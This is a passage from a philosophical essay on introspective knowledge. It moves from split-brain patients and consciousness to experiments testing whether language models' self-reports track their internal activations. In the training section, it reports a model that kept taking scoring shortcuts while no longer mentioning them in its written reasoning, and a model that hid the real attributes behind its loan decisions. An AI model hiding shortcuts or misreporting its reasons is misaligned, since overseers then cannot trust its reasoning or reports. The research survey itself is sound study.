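Peter Carruthers relies instead on split-brain patients, in whom surgery has cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. These patients sometimes give made-up explanations of their actions, which seem as obvious to them as anyone's own explanations do. Carruthers concludes that nobody has any warrant she can recognize for thinking that she has direct access to her own attitudes. Silins replies that a misleading reason is still a reason. If a white wall looks red, for example, you have a reason to believe it is red. If Carruthers means a warrant that guarantees the truth, ordinary people may have one that the patients lack, as disjunctivists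 say of people who really see a cup. This answers the claim that nobody has any warrant, but an ordinary person who appeals to a warrant that guarantees the truth is in the same position as the agent who tries to distinguish herself from her twin in the vat.

### Whether the match is a coincidence

Even if the agent is right that she is conscious, she may be right only by luck. In principle, we can explain why she says "I am conscious" and "I see red" by describing processes in her brain, without mentioning consciousness. Chalmers thinks these processes could have run without consciousness. If so, he says, it seems lucky that consciousness accompanies them, and "somewhat miraculous" that her conviction that she is conscious is true. She resembles the drugged agent, who would have had the same hallucination even if the table had been empty.

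An acquaintance theorist can reply that a creature without consciousness could not make the same judgment, because the experience is part of the judgment. But the creature would say the same words for the same physical reasons, so we would still need to explain why people's words fit their experiences.

Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, doubts that the mere possibility of the same processes running without consciousness creates a problem. On one version of the identity theory, pain and other experiences are identical to certain carbon-based states of the brain. Silicon creatures could then run the same computations and make the same reports without having experiences. But they would have silicon states that played the same role and were just as valuable. It would be no more miraculous that our reports accompany carbon states instead of silicon ones than that our lakes contain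 water instead of twater.

Pautz thinks a serious problem arises only if we make three further assumptions: experiences are distinct from all physical and functional states; they provide reasons by their very nature, as pain gives a person a reason to want it to stop; and the physical world is causally closed, so experiences do not intervene in it. On these assumptions, a brain state causes the agent to pull her hand out of a fire, and a law links that brain state to a separate experience of pain, which gives her a reason to do so. What brain states cause thus agrees with what the accompanying experiences give reason for. Pautz calls this agreement *normative harmony* and asks why it always holds.

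The laws linking brain states to experiences could apparently have been different. In one of Pautz's examples, every brain state produces the same mild sensation, like floating in a lukewarm pool, while people go on talking about colors and avoiding fires. In another, oranges taste like rotten flesh, but people eat them eagerly and say they are delicious. Even if the actual laws hold by necessity, we would still have no explanation of why they all happen to produce experiences that fit our behavior. Someone who rejects causal closure could explain the fit, since experiences might then guide behavior through the reasons they provide.

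Identity theorists reply that no coincidence needs explaining, because the pain *is* the brain state that makes her withdraw her hand. They also deny that experiences provide reasons by their nature. On their view, a sensation justifies a belief if it is part of a reliable way of forming beliefs, and it is good, roughly, if people desire it. Since desires show in how people act, it is no surprise that people seek good sensations and avoid bad ones.

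Pautz agrees that the identity theory would avoid the problem, but he rejects it. He thinks it obvious that some experiences are good or bad by their nature, and that describing a pattern of brain activity leaves out the colors and shapes a person experiences. He also considers denying that people have experiences, but doubts this would help, since the illusion of pain might itself provide reasons that happened to fit behavior. He says he has no good solution.

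If the identity theorists are right, the agent's judgment that she is in pain can depend on the pain itself, so it need not match the pain by luck. On the view that Pautz finds puzzling, her judgment may still be safe, because the laws linking brains and experiences are the same in every nearby world. But safety may not be enough for knowledge. Temp's beliefs are also safe, because a helper adjusts the room's temperature to match his thermometer. The laws would match the agent's experiences to her reports in much the same way, but with no helper to explain the match.

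## Whether a language model can trust its own introspective reports

Researchers can sometimes check a language model's report of an internal state by examining that state directly, which nobody can yet do for a person's report of a pain or a motive. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. As it does so, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record and change to test whether the model is in the state it reports. They can do this without assuming that the state is conscious.

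Suppose a model gives the date of a battle and adds, "I'm not sure about that date," and suppose some pattern in its activations tracks how likely its answer is to be right. The report matches the model's internal state if this pattern indicates low confidence. If the model produces the same words when the pattern indicates high confidence, the report and the state don't match, which is the model's version of a skeptical scenario.

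A mismatch can happen in at least three ways. The model may be repeating human text, since it learned from people who often write that they are unsure of dates. It may have inferred the report from the conversation, for instance because the user has just questioned the date. Or reward may have shaped the report, since if graders preferred modest-sounding answers, training made them more likely whatever the model's confidence was.

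Each of these can also produce a true report by luck. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual type of language model, only because its developers trained it to. He therefore requires a report to be *grounded*, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. Lewis asked for something similar when he denied that the drugged agent sees the cup. Lindsey also requires the state to influence the report internally. A model fails this requirement if it concludes that something is wrong with it by reading its own strange answers, much as Schwitzgebel's wife could tell from his face that he was angry.

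### Planting a thought

Lindsey tests for grounding with a technique he calls concept injection. To find the activations that represent bread, he records a model's activations as it responds to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. He then adds the difference to the model's activations while it reads a new prompt. This prompt tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so a systematic difference in the answers must come from the altered activations.

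He counts a trial as a success only if the model claims to detect a thought before mentioning the injected word, and then names that word correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the Anthropic models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time with the best choice of injection strength and layer (one of the successive stages of a model's computation). In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

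Lindsey checked whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also checked whether the model claims to detect a thought only so that it can talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When he told it that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

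Even so, the reports are patchy. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Successful reports often include details that he could not verify, such as the claim that the thought feels "overly intense". When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model was aware of the injection.

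Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, only appeared to detect injections. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that when strong injections were made in the earliest layer, the model answered a yes-or-no question about them with 97% accuracy, after the researchers corrected for its usual preference for "no". But the injections increased its tendency to say yes by just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

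Asking *where* the injection is avoids this problem. Hahami and colleagues showed the same model ten sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. For injections in early layers, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but its accuracy fell to chance for later layers.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed models' activations at random. These disturbances had no meaning, so they could not nudge the models toward related words. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models tested could identify which of two sentences had been disturbed with at least about 80% accuracy, and most reached 100%. The models could also still answer simple questions about the sentences, such as which was about animals, so they were not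 just picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. Some models were less reliable when asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, with false alarms on up to 12.6% of undisturbed sentences.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that models can detect that something is unusual when a concept is injected, but they can't reliably identify the concept and fall back on common guesses such as "apple". If a researcher happens to inject the concept of an apple, a model that guesses "apple" is right by luck, like the drugged agent who hallucinates a cup that happens to be there.

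### Answers that don't require introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass some of these tests by detecting anything odd, whether in its activations or in the prompt. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported an injected thought in this condition too when its only other option was to report nothing unusual. They then let models choose between an altered prompt, an altered internal state and no alteration. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance, and the two other models they tested also failed to tell altered prompts from altered states.

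The model mistakenly reports an injected thought when the only unusual thing is a sentence in its prompt that anyone can read. Lindsey's control trials could not reveal such errors because their prompts contained nothing comparable. However, Singh and colleagues did not test Claude models, so their results don't show that Claude would make the same mistake.

They also re-examine a test that asks a model to predict labels based on its own activations. Researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce, show the model some labeled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the model, so success on the test does not by itself show that the model can monitor its activations. When the labels no longer depended on the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better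 than they would have by always choosing the more common label.

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Binder and colleagues, in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, trained one model to predict its own behavior and another to predict the first model's behavior from the same facts. The first model did better, which suggests that it used information about itself that the other lacked. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect*, compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of another model with nearly the same knowledge. Binder and colleagues trained their model for the task, so this kind of self-knowledge may require training.

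Locating an injection may not require much self-knowledge either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers have released versions from many stages of training. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, and compared its answers with the model's own.

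| Stage of training | Classifier's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) Before any training, when the network's connections were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. An injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model could learn to report it without being able to examine anything else about itself. Similarly, a person can tell which of her arms hurts without knowing why she chose one pair of stockings over another. Rubin and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the same trace as their classifier, but their results show that a model can contain information about its own state long before it can report it.

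### What training does to reports

Models that have only learned to predict text are poor at detecting injected thoughts. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, and at about the same rate in trials with one. Its claims therefore carried no information, as we would expect if it was only continuing the text plausibly. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Examples from any of several subjects were enough, so the training did not have to be about introspection.

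Training can also suppress accurate reports. Macar and colleagues suspected that Gemma had learned to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse certain requests. When they removed the pattern of activations associated with refusal, Gemma's rate of detecting injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So Gemma had often denied injections that it had the means to detect.

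Reward can change what a model writes without a matching change in what it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehavior. In a small training run, Google penalized shortcuts, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task, and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but the signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

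The comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. Google did not use this run in any product, but similar accidents have happened elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward system during training and affected several Claude models. The same pressure may have been present in those models' training, though this doesn't show that they became less candid.

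A model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones even when nobody penalizes its reasoning. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a model that learned, through reward, to approve loans based on attributes such as nationality. It rarely mentioned those attributes when it explained its decisions. This resembles choice blindness, except that the experimenters knew the real reason because they had trained the model to use it.

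Developers could instead train models to report accurately, but a model can learn to give accurate reports without relying on the state it is reporting. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activity of a single artificial neuron, using its real values as the correct answers. The models became accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a different one, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to rely on something that usually accompanied the neuron's activity, a problem the researchers call *causal bypass*. Similarly, someone who knows when the heating comes on can report a room's temperature accurately by looking at the clock, but she will be wrong if somebody opens a window.

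Tang and colleagues largely solved this problem by replacing the neuron's value at random *during* training, so that only a model that tracked the value itself could do well. The reports were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) finds that long training on a decision task can lead a model to describe its learned preferences correctly, even if nobody has trained it to describe them.

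### Whether any of this is introspection

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may really introspect, and may even be better at it than people. One of the five objections they discuss is that a model's training data gives it no direct route to self-knowledge, because the text is about other things and mostly written by people. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* similarly argues that a system learning to predict what others write gains no obvious advantage from examining itself.

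The internet's many examples of people introspecting teach a model what introspective reports sound like, so it could learn to repeat them without being in the states they describe. Later training is a more promising source of self-knowledge. If developers reward a model for admitting ignorance exactly when it would otherwise have been wrong, they encourage it to develop an internal measure of confidence and base its answers on it. *Introspection in LLMs* suggests a mechanism of this sort. Experiments like Lindsey's also count against the objection, since they show that some reports depend on internal states, however the models acquired the ability.

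Models could eventually become better than people at introspection. The choice blindness experiments showed that people's reports about themselves are not always accurate, and developers can check a model's reports against its activations and correct the model. But a success rate of 20% does not show that models are already better than people.

Whether models introspect at all depends partly on what introspection is. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish defend the view that a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that it can use to control its behavior. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, thinks this definition is too broad, because many systems regulate themselves by monitoring their own states without introspecting. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low might be an example, though Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a battery level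 is not a mental state.

Zakharova also argues that a model lacks a persisting subject whose states it could report. The model may play a character who seems to introspect, but a novelist can also write the diary of a character who doesn't exist. The novelist is at least a persisting subject, whereas the model's character is produced by a series of separate computations, which may run in different data centers.

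Her other argument is about mistaken identity. If you judge by introspection that you are in pain, you can be wrong about many things, but apparently not about *who* is in pain. Zakharova thinks models can make this mistake because they base their reports on text that could equally support a judgment about another system. For example, researchers have asked a model to estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The model may do this by looking at what it has written, and it could estimate another system's temperature from that system's writing in the same way.

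This is a good objection to the temperature test but a weaker one to concept injection, which changes only the model's internal state and not the text. In another experiment, which is harder to classify, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as its own. It was therefore drawing on internal states that the text did not reveal, and it was still wrong about who had produced the word. People can make similar mistakes about their own actions, so the result doesn't show that models never introspect, but it does show that a model with internal evidence can still misidentify who did something.

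Singh and colleagues set a different standard, on which introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that monitors the first. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, its answer depends on its internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injections to internal features that respond to them and switch off other features that would otherwise produce a "no". Singh and colleagues reply that this mechanism could still be a general detector of oddities.

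These disputes matter less if we only want to know whether a report is veridical, because a report of low confidence can match the model's state, and depend on it, whether or not a second process is involved. Zakharova's point about the subject is more fundamental. If nobody is there to be the subject of the report, the report may be accurate and useful to us, but the model doesn't *know* that it is accurate.

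### How remote the mismatches are

Even if a model can know things in whatever sense the question requires, it still needs grounds for ranking mismatches as more remote than matches.

If remoteness is low probability, the answer depends on what the model reports and how common the state is. We can apply Bayes's theorem to the rates that Macar and colleagues measured for Gemma, with invented figures for how often an injection occurs:

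| Model | Trials with an injection | Chance that "yes" is right | Chance that "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Half | 100% | 53% |
| Refusal pattern removed | Half | 90% | 72% |
| Refusal pattern removed | One in 1,000 | 0.9% | 99.96% |

In the experiment, the standard model should trust a "yes" but hardly ever a "no", because it misses most injections. In ordinary use, injections are rare, so a "no" would nearly always be right, but only because there would usually be nothing to detect. A "yes" would be far less trustworthy than in the experiment. The 100% in the table assumes that the standard model never gives a false alarm. Suppose it gave one in every 1,000 trials without an injection, a rate that a few hundred trials could easily miss. If injections also occurred in only one in 1,000 trials, about nine in ten of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

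The result is similar if we consider how easily a report could have been wrong. In an injection experiment, a model that misses most injections could easily have given the same "no" with a thought planted in it. Small changes in the set-up can also matter a great deal. Rubin and colleagues found that moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 of a 64-layer model cut the accuracy of its answers from 89.6% to 37.7%. A correct "yes" from Claude may be safe by comparison, as long as nothing strange in the prompt could have produced the same answer.

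Ordinary life ranked above the vat as an explanation because the vat hypothesis needed extra assumptions. With a model, a mismatch between report and state may need fewer assumptions than a match. We already know that the model learned from human text, that it can read the conversation and that reward shaped its answers, and this may be enough to explain why it wrote "I'm not sure about that date." If we suppose that its confidence also played a part, we add a connection between the confidence and the words. The injection experiments justify adding that connection, because the text is the same in both conditions and can't explain the difference. Nobody has done such an experiment for most of what models write about themselves.

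Normality is harder to apply. Smith thinks that a large error by a measuring instrument calls for an explanation because the instrument has a function, but it isn't clear that a model's self-reports have one. The first stage of training favors text that resembles what people write, so a model that falsely reports having cold hands may be doing what this training selected it to do. Later training favors answers that graders like, so a false report need not be a malfunction there either.

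Training for accurate reports could improve the model's position on every ranking. Singh and colleagues mention a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that other researchers trained to detect injections. It detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. Such a model would rarely make errors in similar tests, and its errors would be failures at something it was trained to do. But the work of Tang and colleagues suggests that the training method matters. If developers reward only correct answers, the model may be right for the wrong reasons and make errors when the usual signs of its state don't match its actual state.

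### Reading about its own reliability

If grounds can be facts, a model with suitable training might know that its report is veridical without any evidence about its own reliability. If grounds must be reasons the model has, test results are an obvious source. A model could read Lindsey's paper during a conversation or learn about it in training.

This would be better than bootstrapping, in which an agent checks her color vision by using that same color vision. Lindsey knew which concept he had injected without asking the model, so his results are independent evidence about its reports. A model that reads the results has to trust the text, which a user could have fabricated, but people who learn about their own biases from a psychology paper also have to trust what they read.

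Reading the results could also change a model's reports. A model that has read that it tends to overlook injected thoughts may become more willing to report one, whether or not one is there. It would then be inferring its report from the conversation, and the published rates might no longer apply to it.

The experiments may also test the wrong states. Most of them test whether a model can report something researchers planted, whereas doubt about the date of a battle arises as a model answers a question. Tang and colleagues found that their models used overlapping but distinct components to report natural and substituted values. A model that detects planted thoughts well could therefore still report its own doubts badly.

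Even a test of exactly the right kind of state would show only how often such reports are accurate. If 99% of them were accurate, this report could still be wrong. A model that ruled out an error because errors are rare would be reasoning like a lottery ticket holder who rules out winning because few tickets win.

To better judge whether a particular report is accurate, a model needs evidence about that report. Researchers could examine the activations behind "I'm not sure about that date" and tell the model whether they indicated low confidence. They could also look for signs that the confidence influenced the words. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* makes some progress toward this kind of evidence. In models that described their preferences accurately, the parts of the network that mattered for making a decision and for reporting a preference were more alike than in models that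 did not. So far, this comparison only distinguishes between models, in a restricted setting, and can't show whether an individual report is accurate.

If such a method worked for single reports, a model could learn that its report about the date was accurate, and not by chance. But it would learn this from the researchers' measurements, which would give anyone else who saw them an equally good reason to believe it.
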